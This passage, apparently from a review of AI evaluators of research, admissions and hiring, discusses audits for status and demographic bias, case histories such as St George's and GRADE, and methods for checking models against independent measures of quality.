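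Macharla Vasu and colleagues also varied other signs of an author's standing. Every model more often gave the higher rating to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none, and nearly all favored senior researchers over undergraduates. Gender had smaller effects, which differed in direction between models.

### Null and reversed results

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation in 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. The audit tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which predate the conference's September 2025 deadline and so could not have seen the papers in training.

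Qwen gave papers an average score of 7.44 when the authors were at highly ranked institutions, 7.38 when they were at obscure ones and 7.43 when no authors were named. The other model's averages were just as close. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a figure in the abstract that contradicted a table. With ordinary instructions, the models caught about 12% of the errors, and affiliation did not significantly change that rate.

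This null result is weaker than it looks, because the models barely responded to quality either. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models read only the text, they gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2. They may have scored obscure and famous authors alike because they scored nearly all papers alike. The gap of 0.06 points between the two kinds of institution is tiny on a ten-point scale, but it is more substantial relative to the gap between good and bad papers, which was at most 0.2 points. Alharbi's obscure institutions were also fictitious, so the audit tested unfamiliar names rather than real reputations.

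In another audit from August 2026, *Need or Reputation?*, some models preferred the less advantaged person. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The two had the same academic rank, but one came from a country in the Global North and the other from the Global South, a loose term for mostly poorer countries. Each pair appeared in both orders because models tend to favour the first option.

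| Model | Chose the person from the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% |
| Gemma 3n | 15% |

The three larger models seem to have responded to need more than to region. They nearly always chose people from the poorest countries, such as Rwanda and Uganda, but chose people from Qatar or Kuwait much less often, though these rich countries are on the same list of Global South countries. When both countries had the same income, the preference was weak or absent. The two small models favoured the Global North at any income. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that fairness training may explain the difference, but the two groups of models also differ in size and training data.

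The result shows that the direction of an effect can depend on the model, so an audit of one model can't rule out bias in another. It doesn't show that these models would overrate papers from poor countries, because helping someone who can't afford an article is reasonable and doesn't require any view about the quality of their research.

The audit's results also depended on the form of the question. In a pilot, the models received one request at a time and approved all of them, whatever the country. The preferences appeared only when the models had to choose between two people. An evaluator that seems fair when it judges papers one at a time could likewise show a preference when a conference uses it to fill a limited number of places.

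### Effects that cancel out on average

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested much newer models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov asked them to rate the writing in four short documents from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model rated every combination 152 times, so chance accounts for little of the larger differences. The table shows the average rating with Chen's name minus the average with Sergey's.

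| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Chess article | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Gemini rated the exam answer higher under Chen's name and the book extract lower. The two effects mostly cancelled out, so the name hardly changed the average ratings. The differences are small on a ten-point scale, but less so given that all the ratings in the experiment were between 2.5 and 6.8.

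Four documents are too few to show how common this is, so Popov repeated the test with 90 texts written by AI and a wider set of labels. For GPT and Gemini, a little over 60% of the variation due to labels was consistent from text to text. For Claude it was about 18%, so most of a label's effect depended on the text.

The effect of the author label also depended on how the text reached the model. In a small exploratory test on the exam answer, labelling the document as Claude's own work raised Claude's rating by 0.69 points in the main set-up, made almost no difference in a second set-up, and lowered the rating by 0.28 points when Claude opened the document as a file. An audit should therefore use the same software and document format that the evaluator will use in practice.

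Popov's labels carried no academic prestige, and the task was to rate writing rather than research. The results still show a weakness in most name-swap audits, which report averages over many papers. An average near zero means that neither group gains overall, but a different name could still have changed the score of an individual paper, which is what a rejected author cares about. Auditors could report how much the effect varies between papers, as long as they repeat each test often enough to separate real variation from chance.

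### When the model can tell who wrote the paper

A name-swap audit changes the stated author, but the model may still be able to identify the real one. Before their audit, Howell and colleagues deleted the authors' names from the ten papers they planned to use and asked GPT-4o-mini who had written them. It answered correctly for six. The model had no internet access, and the journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended, but that data already included the titles and authors from preprints and news coverage. Howell and colleagues reworded the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name the authors.

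An audit that changes the author's name on a paper can miss much of a model's favouritism if the model recognises who really wrote it. Suppose a model adds 10 points to a paper when it believes the author is famous, and the audit gives it two copies of each paper, one under a famous name and one under an unknown name. For six papers out of ten, the model recognises the real author and ignores the name on the page, so both copies get the same score. The other four papers each show a gap of 10 points, and the audit reports an average gap of 4. If the model recognised every author, the audit would report zero.

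Asking a model to name the authors is a useful check, but it can miss partial recognition. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, models gave patchy and inconsistent answers when asked openly who had written a paper. But when one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the title and abstract and five candidates who worked on similar topics, it picked the right author 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The papers came out after the model was trained, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

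In the same study, 20 graduate researchers gave 100 answers in total and picked the right author only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Such a small sample of graduate researchers is a poor guide to what an experienced reviewer could do.

Software can do much better when it has more text and is trained for the task. *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on papers by 2,070 prolific authors, using the main text and the surnames in the reference list.

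| What the model read | Possible authors | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Main text and surnames in the references | 2,070 | 73% |
| First 512 words | 2,070 | Over 60% |
| Title and abstract | 5, from unrelated fields | 69% |
| Title and abstract | 5, working on similar topics | 42% |

The first two rows come from Bauersfeld and colleagues, who counted an answer as correct if it named any one of a paper's authors. They found that self-citations raised accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, so removing the reference list, as Konan and colleagues did, takes away one of the best clues. The last two rows show how much a model relies on topic, which nobody can remove from a paper. Removing an author's style may not hide their identity either. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) matched anonymous reviews to papers by the same researchers, and some of the link remained even after an AI had rewritten the text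 to hide the writer's style.

These tests were easier than identifying the author of a real submission, because the right answer was always on the list. Bauersfeld and colleagues also had about 100 papers by each author to learn from. But an evaluator can favour high-status authors without identifying them, by detecting that a paper probably comes from a well-funded laboratory or a famous department. That should be easier than picking out one person.

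An evaluator that works this way can pass a name-swap audit. In the worked example of the biased committee, the model that guessed status from a cue in the text scored equally good papers 16 points apart. The name on the submission is not part of the model's input, so an audit that changed it would find no effect despite this gap.

A pass therefore supports only the conclusion that showing the stated name makes little difference on average. That is useful to know if people paste whole manuscripts, including the author line, into a chatbot. A conference or journal that runs its own evaluator can more simply delete the names before the model reads anything, as Howell and colleagues recommend.

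### What fine-tuning adds

These audits all test general models given instructions, not evaluators fine-tuned on past decisions. The preferences they find therefore come from general training, which includes much of what people have written about famous universities and scientists.

Howell and colleagues looked for such associations by asking a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. Because these people were invented, the model's training data contained no committee decisions about them. The model gave those at prestigious universities more publications and citations, and gave them tenure far more often, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions.

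In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) deliberately chose models with no special training in scoring. They added either an invented CV or the name of a famous researcher to each abstract. A CV gives the model new information, whereas a famous name can affect the score only through what the model learned in training. Both additions raised some scores and lowered others. The smaller models were less affected, perhaps because they contain less information about who is famous.

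To find out what a record of decisions adds, someone would have to run the same swaps on the same model before and after fine-tuning. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the predicted chance of acceptance:

| | Famous university | Obscure university | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52% | 50% | 2 points |
| After fine-tuning | 64% | 55% | 9 points |

Here, fine-tuning added 7 of the 9 points in the gap. An auditor who tested only the finished evaluator would blame the committee's decisions for all 9, including the 2 already present in the general model. Testing only the general model would miss most of the gap. Fine-tuning could also narrow the gap if the names in the training data did not help predict the decisions.

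A gap in percentage points can understate a preference if the general model is very lenient, like some that Verma described. If it gives papers from the obscure university a 97% chance of acceptance, the gap can't exceed 3 points, however strong the preference. Comparing odds, as Tomkins and colleagues did with human reviewers, largely avoids this problem.

Cost is not much of an obstacle to these audits. Gong and colleagues trained their evaluators cheaply, and Popov's two experiments cost about $84 in total. Auditing an evaluator that reads full papers would cost more.

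However, changing authors' names would reveal little about evaluators like those of Gong, Tong, Konan and their colleagues, who all kept the names out of the input. If an auditor added a name after fine-tuning, any effect would probably come mostly from the model's general training. Anything these evaluators learned about status from the decisions came from the work itself.

An auditor would have to change the cues in the text instead. Some of these can change without affecting the results, as in Konan and colleagues' test of reworded sections. To test for status bias this way, the auditor would rewrite the same paper once in the style of a famous group and once in the style of an obscure one. Other cues, such as whether an experiment used a thousand chips or one, are part of the research, so the auditor can't change them and still have the same paper.

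## Case histories from admissions and hiring

Universities and employers were building models of their own past decisions long before language models existed, and a few of these systems are documented well enough to show what they copied. Several of the cases concern race and sex more than academic standing, but old decisions shape new ones in the same way.

### St George's and its selection panel

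In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to choose which applicants the school should interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how the school's assessors screened applications and wrote rules to imitate them. About a quarter of applicants got past this screening, and about 70% of those received an offer.

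Franglen adjusted the program by hand to match the selection panel's gradings, a process that training now automates. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A Blot on the Profession*, a *BMJ* editorial, that by 1979 these changes had produced a "90-95% correlation" with the panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum gives the same figure as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed, which is a different measure. The school took the figure as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

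The panel's gradings therefore served as the labels. The program's input came from the national application form, which did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, an official inquiry later found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost 3 points on average. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their race or sex.

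Comparing the program's decisions with the panel's could not have exposed the discrimination, because the comparison treated the panel's discriminatory refusals as correct answers. Suppose the panel refused 60 of 2,000 applicants because of their race or sex, and the program matched 93% of the panel's decisions, including those 60. A version that invited the 60 and changed nothing else would have matched only 90%, and so would have scored worse on the school's own test.

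Collier, a senior lecturer at the school at the time, describes how the bias came to light (Collier 2020). A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns, and a manager told him to keep them confidential. Two years later Collier happened to see Evans using the program and asked to see one applicant's score as a white man, then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19, which would have led to an interview, to 37, which would have led to a rejection.

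This audit swapped the name on a single file and found an 18-point gap, which equals the 15 points for race plus 3 for sex that the inquiry found. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which published its findings in February 1988. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, the school accepted the findings.

Nobody knows how biased the assessors were before the program was introduced. Lowry and Macpherson say the program merely reflected existing bias, but a high overall correlation cannot show that it penalised minority applicants by the same amount as the panel had. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, the program may have been more consistent than the people it copied, including in how it penalised minority applicants.

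Counting students would not have revealed the problem either. About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, so St George's looked like one of the fairer schools. The school had also written down its preferences as rules that an inquiry could read.

### GRADE and the applicant's university

From 2013 the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE to help sort applications to its PhD program. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained it on the committee's decisions to admit or reject 1,467 applicants between 2009 and 2012. Its inputs were grades, test scores, research area, preferred adviser, the words in recommendation letters and the applicant's earlier institutions. They did not include publications, awards or who had written the letters. The system estimated each applicant's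 chance of admission from a weighted sum of the inputs and converted the estimate into a score out of five.

The sum included two measures of the applicant's university. The first was whether the university was rated "elite", "good" or "other" on a list the developers drew up by surveying the department's faculty. The second was the logarithm of the odds of admission for the university's past applicants. If the committee had admitted 8 of 20 applicants from one university and 2 of 20 from another, the odds would be 0.67 and 0.11, and the logarithms about −0.4 and −2.2. GRADE adjusted these figures when a university had sent few applicants. For a university that had never sent any, it used the admission rate of universities that had sent no more than two.

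This history was one of the most heavily weighted features, so two students with the same grades, test scores and letters could get different scores because the committee had treated earlier applicants from their universities differently. The committee's decisions alone cannot show how much of that difference was deserved.

GRADE correctly predicted 87.1% of the decisions on 588 applicants in 2013. The committee admitted only 92 of them, so a program that rejected everyone would have been right about 84.4%, or about 16 fewer applicants. Waters and Miikkulainen acknowledge that the accuracy figure means little by itself and emphasise that GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes.

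However, the committee's decisions that year were not independent of GRADE, because reviewers saw its scores and gave 362 files only a quick check of the score instead of a full review. If a low score made reviewers less willing to look for an applicant's strengths, it helped cause a rejection that then counted as a correct prediction. The developers also expected to train later versions on each year's decisions, so those versions would have learned partly from GRADE's own influence on reviewers.

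Waters and Miikkulainen tested for bias by adding gender, ethnicity and national origin to the model's input. The model gave them zero weight, and they concluded that the department admitted students on academic merit. The test does not fully support that conclusion, because their training method sets a feature's weight to exactly zero when it adds too little to the prediction, and it kept only 58 of 427 features. A zero for gender means that gender added little once the model had everything else, including letters and universities that may themselves carry information about gender. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that GRADE might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias, was surprised that no one seemed to have audited scores across groups.

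It is also unclear why the Texas department stopped using GRADE. On 30 November 2020 Yasmeen Musthafa, a physics PhD student, criticised the system on Twitter, and the next day its developers gave a talk about it at the University of Maryland. During the talk, the department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out because such systems could encode bias, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). A university spokesperson then said that the department had stopped using it early that year because it had become hard to maintain. Both reasons may be true, but neither came with evidence about which applicants GRADE had helped or harmed. Miikkulainen told The Register that, as far as they could measure, the process "did not add biases", but this would also be true of a system that faithfully copied a biased committee.

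### Women's colleges and family connections

Amazon's recruiting tool is more famous than GRADE, but much less is publicly known about it. Nearly all the public information comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relied on five anonymous sources. From 2014, Amazon's engineers built 500 models that looked for some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. They trained the models on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. These were the kind of proxy that GRADE's critics feared. Amazon removed the effect of these terms, but the sources said other proxies could have taken their place.

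Dastin does not say whether the labels recorded hiring decisions or something else, and gives no figures for the size of the bias. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations, while Amazon said recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Bias may not have been the main reason Amazon dropped the tool, because it also recommended unqualified people almost at random.

A less well-known medical school model is much better documented and shows how personal ties can enter such a model. In *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*, Keir, Hu and colleagues (2023) used 22,258 applications to the Zucker School of Medicine in New York to train and test a model that predicted which applicants the school had invited to an interview. It was right for 88% of held-out cases. The school usually interviews 700 to 800 of its more than 5,000 applicants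 a year, so predicting that no one was invited would be right about 85% of the time.

One of the most important features was whether the applicant was a "VIP", someone with a strong connection to the institution, such as a relative on its staff. Another was the applicant's science grades, adjusted for a rating of the college that awarded them. Keir and colleagues write that every feature affected the predictions as expected, presumably meaning that a connection helped. They take this as a sign that the model decides "for the right reasons", but it is better evidence that the model reproduces the school's reasons. If the school favours the children of its staff over equally good applicants, the model has learned network bias, and it could do so without subtle cues because the connection was in its input.

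Keir and colleagues hoped to keep the committee's shared values and drop the quirks of individual screeners. They recognise that making decisions more uniform does not remove systemic bias and might strengthen it.

### Rating qualities instead of predicting decisions

Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, trained language models on readers' judgments of application essays rather than on admission decisions. They had 309,594 applications from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Research assistants and 36 admissions officers read 3,131 essays and marked which of seven qualities each showed, such as leadership, perseverance or a wish to help others. The team fine-tuned a separate model for each quality, using only the essay as input.

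| System | What the labels recorded | Signs of group or standing in the input | Outcome used as an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| St George's | The panel's gradings | Sex, surname, place of birth | None reported |
| GRADE | Admission to the PhD program | Earlier universities, letters | None reported |
| Zucker School of Medicine | Invitation to interview | Family ties, ethnicity, rating of the college | None reported |
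| Lira and colleagues | Seven qualities in an essay | Whatever the essay reveals | Graduation within six years |

The models' scores barely differed between demographic groups. The average gap was about 0.06 standard deviations for the models trained on admissions officers' ratings, compared with 0.38 for standardised test scores. Accuracy was also similar across groups. After a correction for multiple tests, about a tenth of the comparisons showed a difference, and these favoured the disadvantaged group about as often as the other.

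Essays do contain social cues. Lira and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the content and style of essays to the University of California tracked family income more closely than SAT scores did. The models seem to have made little use of such cues because the human ratings hardly differed between groups. This fits Isley and colleagues' formula, since a model can inherit little bias from labels with almost no gap between groups. In the one clear exception, which also fits the formula, the human raters saw more wish to help others in women's essays, and the models scored women higher on this trait by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

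Similar averages do not prove that the ratings were fair, because they could also occur if one group wrote about leadership more often and raters marked it down. Comparing the scores with graduation helps because the raters did not decide who graduated. It also largely avoids the problem of selective labels, since someone whom one college rejected could still graduate from another. The scores predicted graduation about equally well in every group.

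They did not predict it strongly. Overall, 78% of the students graduated within six years. For a student at that average, scoring one standard deviation higher on the wish to help others went with a chance of about 82%, or 80% after accounting for test scores, background and activities. Even a model trained directly on graduation did only modestly better from the essays, and graduation depends partly on whether a student can afford the fees. So the check could have caught a large failure for one group, but it says little about whether the seven qualities deserve weight in admissions. (Researchers have also tested hiring algorithms on later outcomes.)

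Narrow labels do not prevent shortcuts either. Lira and colleagues report that the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" gets an extremely high score for wanting to help others. Their essays also date from long before chatbots. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, a 2026 study of one program's applicants, found that in 2023 and 2024 the program was much less likely to admit people who had submitted one or more essays flagged as AI-written, although the flagged essays were stronger on average. An evaluator trained on those decisions might learn to penalise a style of writing, whether a person or an AI produced it.

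### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech began using a related system in the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Louis Hickman, one of Lira's co-authors, leads the research team. Two people used to score each short essay, but now one person and an AI model do. Fortune (2025) reports that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. The reader sees only the question and the answer, according to COWC's *College Admissions News*. People still make the final decisions.

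Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) explain that a second person reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. When both readers were human, the limit was four points. The stricter limit should catch more careless scores, but it cannot catch a bias that the human and the model share. Suppose an essay deserves a 9, but past readers usually took three points off for its unfamiliar style. If the human and the model both give it a 6, no second person reads it. A model without the bias would have given it a 9, and the three-point difference would have sent the essay to a second person.

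The university says it rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its announcements include no figures. The design is more cautious than St George's because the model scores essays and does not choose applicants. Outsiders still know less about its behaviour than about that of Lira and colleagues' models, which were never used in real decisions.

### How cases reach the public

These histories show that models inherit preferences from past selections, and that the features involved include a surname, a birthplace, an earlier university, a family tie and the word "women's". They cannot show how often this happens, because they are not a random sample. The public learned about St George's through a chance visit to an office and about Amazon's tool through leaks. GRADE had been in print for seven years before a talk drew attention to it.

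Publicly known cases could greatly overstate how common discrimination is. Suppose 10 of 100 selection systems discriminate, and half of those become public, but only 3 of the other 90 do. Five of the eight known systems would then be discriminatory, though only 10% of all systems are. Known cases could also understate discrimination if institutions hide their worst systems and publish papers about their best.

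## Audits against a different measure of quality

Of the admissions models described so far, only those of Lira and colleagues were checked against a measure that the original judges had not produced, graduation within six years. A measure of quality that is separate from the decisions a model learned from is called an independent criterion. An auditor uses it to compare cases from different groups that the model scored equally. If one group does better on the independent criterion, the model may be underrating that group.

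### Health costs and health needs

The best-known audit of this kind comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used algorithm's scores with patients' medical records. The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's costs.

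At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Their costs at equal scores were about the same, so the algorithm was good at the task its developers had set, and testing it on held-out costs would have revealed no problem. The bias came from using cost as the label. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

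Obermeyer and colleagues simulated moving places in the programme from healthier White patients above the cut-off to sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to try a label that combined health and cost. With that label, the gap in illness between Black and white patients with equal scores fell by 84%.

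The count of chronic conditions is also flawed, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. But this flaw would make Black patients look healthier than they were, so it can't explain why they looked sicker.

### The same audit for a paper evaluator

For an evaluator of papers, acceptance corresponds to cost and quality to illness. The committee in the earlier worked example gave high-status papers a bonus of 0.2. An evaluator that saw both quality and status would predict a 60% chance of acceptance for a low-status paper of quality 0.5 and for a high-status paper of quality 0.3. The committee accepts both kinds 60% of the time, so the predictions match its decisions. A fair second measure of quality would rate the low-status papers 0.2 higher, which is the size of the committee's bonus.

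Evaluators also misread papers, and these errors can create a quality gap between equally rated groups even without bias. Suppose 60% of high-status papers are good, but only 20% of low-status ones are. An evaluator that ignores status rates 80% of good papers and 20% of weak ones as "promising". Out of 100 high-status papers, it rates 48 good ones and 8 weak ones as promising, so 86% of that group is good. Out of 100 low-status papers, it rates 16 good ones and 16 weak ones as promising, so only 50% are good. An auditor who sees that high-status papers are better at the same rating might wrongly conclude that the evaluator is biased against famous institutions.

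An auditor can help separate these cases by also comparing the committee's decisions on papers with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs. The table applies if the committee favours high-status papers.

| Evaluator | Committee's decisions at equal scores | Quality at equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reads quality accurately and has learned the bonus | Same acceptance rate | Low-status papers better |
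| Reads quality accurately and has no clue to status | More high-status papers accepted | No difference |
| Misreads some papers, has no clue to status, in a field where high-status papers are better on average | More high-status papers accepted | High-status papers better |

If low-status papers are no better than others on average, finding that they are better than other papers with the same scores is strong evidence of bias, because misreading would push the result the other way. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that there is no bias, because misreading could be hiding a bonus for status.

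The audit also needs a lot of papers. Suppose experts judge about half the papers with a given score to be sound. An auditor then needs about 390 papers in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between them, and about 1,570 in each to detect a difference of 5 points.

A second measure can also help developers decide which inputs to give a model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that when the label is a proxy, adding a feature can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the real outcome worse. For example, a person's neighbourhood may help to predict arrest because police patrol some areas more heavily, even if it does little to predict who commits crimes. Similarly, if papers with polished figures are accepted more often but have less reliable results than otherwise similar papers,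 an evaluator trained on acceptance decisions would judge reliability better without the figures.

### Choosing the second measure

The table compares six candidate measures. The waiting times are rough estimates, and the last column gives the most likely effect of an author's fame on each measure when quality is the same.

| Criterion | Usual wait | Work it covers | Likely effect of fame |
|---|---|---|---|
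| Re-review by blinded experts | Weeks | Anything the auditor can obtain, including rejected papers | Small advantage |
| Replication | Months to years | Studies that someone chose to repeat | Unclear |
| Errors found later | Months to years | Mainly work that people read closely | Disadvantage |
| Retraction | Often years | A tiny share of published papers | Unclear |
| Long-run use | Five years or more | Mainly tools, methods and applied results | Advantage |
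| Citations | Two years or more | Published papers and preprints | Advantage |

Re-review looks the most practical. New experts read the anonymised papers and rate them without knowing the evaluator's score or the original decision. Where a conference publishes its rejected papers, as ICLR does, they can rate those too. *SoundnessBench* already does something similar for research proposals on a small scale. Status can still affect the ratings if the experts recognise the authors, as many reviewers did in the blinding trials. The experts may also share the original committee's tastes. An auditor can limit this by recruiting people from outside the dominant groups and asking narrow questions, such as whether the evidence supports the main claim. To offset random disagreement among the experts, the auditor only needs to include more papers.

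Replication means repeating a study to see whether the result holds. It depends less on opinion, but it works mainly for experiments and data analysis, and it needs funding. Even a large project may repeat only about 100 studies, far fewer than the audit needs. People often choose famous findings to replicate, so replicated studies are not typical. Well-funded laboratories may also find it easier to help others repeat their work, by sharing materials or staff time. As Hullman's example showed, replication can be informative about one property of a study and useless for another.

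Judging papers by errors found later favours obscure authors, because fewer people read their work and even serious errors may go unnoticed. Fear of offending a powerful author could have the opposite effect by discouraging readers from reporting errors. An auditor can avoid much of this bias by removing the names and searching every paper for errors in the same way. AI makes such a search affordable, although the older models that Alharbi tested missed most planted errors.

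Retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published paper, is too rare to help much in comparing groups at equal scores. It also depends on whether anyone complains and whether the authors' institution investigates, so a paper may remain unretracted because it is sound or because few people have read it.

Long-run use could mean that engineers adopt a method, doctors follow a finding or companies build on a patent. This comes closest to what many funders want from research, but a large company can increase the use of its own tools by promoting them, and much good theoretical work never gets used in a way anyone can count. Citations cover far more papers, but famous authors have the advantage already discussed.

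### An AI reviewer tested on later citations

Because citations are available for thousands of papers, they are an obvious first test for AI reviewers. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, used them to compare a model trained on reviewers' ratings with one trained further on citations. They collected 19,317 machine-learning papers submitted to major conferences between 2018 and 2025. They first fine-tuned a small language model to write reviews and ratings for 16,861 of the papers. Then they continued its training on accepted papers, with a reward for ratings close to

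target rating = citations ÷ 5, up to a maximum of 10

A paper with 20 citations should get a 4, and one with 50 or more should get a 10. The model earned an extra reward for giving at least 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations.

They tested both models on papers that one conference had rejected and another venue later published. They kept these 2,365 papers out of both stages of training. The main results cover the 1,000 most cited.

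| Source of the rating or prediction | Rank correlation with later citations |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.49 |
| Simple models using features such as topic, year, venue and author information | Up to 0.53 |
| Language model trained on reviewers' ratings | 0.68 |
| The same model trained further on citations | 0.78 |

Across all 2,365 papers, the correlation for the last model was 0.61. The model trained on reviewers' ratings predicted citations better than the reviewers themselves, as Goldberg's models of clinicians had done with diagnoses. But Rasool and colleagues can't rule out that part of its advantage came from knowledge of the papers acquired in general training. On 218 papers that first appeared after June 2024, both models still did better than the reviewers, but training on citations added only 0.05 to the correlation.

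The correlation of almost 0.5 for human reviewers is puzzling because their average rating was 5.32 for the most-cited tenth of the 1,000 papers and 5.06 for the least-cited tenth. With a correlation that high, the averages should normally differ by much more.

The final model would have rescued few of the papers. Of the 211 that received at least 29 citations, it rated about 20 at 7 or higher. The model trained only on reviews rated about nine that high, and the human reviewers about three. Some of this improvement is only because the final model gave higher ratings overall, averaging 0.87 points above the reviewers across the 1,000 papers.

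Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on citations and then testing it on citations is circular, and that they did not check for fairness across institutions. Removing the authors' names changed the correlation by less than 0.04, which rules out heavy reliance on the names but not on subtler cues.

An auditor could take the model trained only on reviews and check whether papers from little-known institutions later received more citations than other papers with the same scores. Because famous authors have a citation advantage, a higher count would be good evidence that the model had learned from reviewers' ratings to underrate papers from little-known institutions. The auditor would learn little from a lower count, since that advantage could explain it.

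The test set also leaves out most rejected work, since the 2,365 papers are 23% of the 10,253 rejected papers in the data. Authors kept trying to publish the included papers and often had time to improve them, and the researchers did not systematically compare the rejected versions with the published ones. A paper's later citations may therefore reflect changes that the first reviewers never saw.

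### When a rejection removes the outcome

Many rejected papers remain available as preprints, but an employer can't observe how a rejected applicant would have done the job. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new methods for testing AI systems despite such selective labels, where the decision determines which outcomes are observed.

One approach relies on some judges being more lenient than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) calls its version contraction. Suppose a journal randomly assigns 100 papers to each of two editors. The lenient editor accepts 40 and the strict one accepts 20. An auditor uses the evaluator to rank the lenient editor's 40 papers and drops the 20 with the lowest scores, which leaves as many as the strict editor accepted. If 14 of the evaluator's 20 hold up over time, compared with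 10 of the strict editor's, the evaluator has chosen better. The auditor doesn't have to guess how a rejected paper would have done, because the lenient editor published all 40.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in leniency between judges to study bail decisions, which determine whether defendants are jailed before trial. Only released defendants have a chance to commit another crime, so the records don't show whether jailed defendants would have done so. The paper estimated that using an algorithm's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It cautioned that judges may also care about other things, such as racial inequality. Editors may similarly care about novelty or the balance of subjects, so an evaluator that beats them on reliability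 is not necessarily better at their whole job.

Contraction only shows what happens when an evaluator is stricter than the most lenient judge. If no editor accepts papers in an unfamiliar style, those papers still have no outcomes, however much the editors differ in other ways.

Some leniency methods also assume that a judge who is more lenient overall is more lenient with every kind of case. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example with 600 people who were negligent and 400 who were careful. One judge finds 95% of the negligent people and 5% of the careful people liable. Another finds 55% of the negligent people and 45% of the careful people liable. The first judge finds more people liable overall (59% compared with 51%) but is much more lenient with careful people. Similarly, an editor who accepts more papers overall could accept fewer from obscure institutions,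 so an auditor should check leniency separately for each group.

### Trying less familiar applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied 88,666 job applications to a large American company, mostly for work in business and data analysis. Recruiters rejected 95% of the applicants after reading their applications, without meeting them. The company hired about 10% of those it interviewed. These later hiring decisions provided a second measure of how well the recruiters had chosen.

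The researchers built a model that imitated the recruiters. Given one applicant who got an interview and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 77% of the time, so it had learned the recruiters' preferences fairly well. But among the applicants who got interviews, those with higher scores were no more likely to be hired, and if anything slightly less likely, so those preferences didn't help predict the company's final decision.

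The recruiters may have already removed the worst applicants, which would hide their skill among the rest. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so differences in leniency helped to test this. A fairly lenient recruiter, at the 75th percentile, approved 50% more applicants than a fairly strict one, at the 25th. If recruiters could recognise good candidates, the company should have hired a larger share of the strict recruiters' picks, but it did not.

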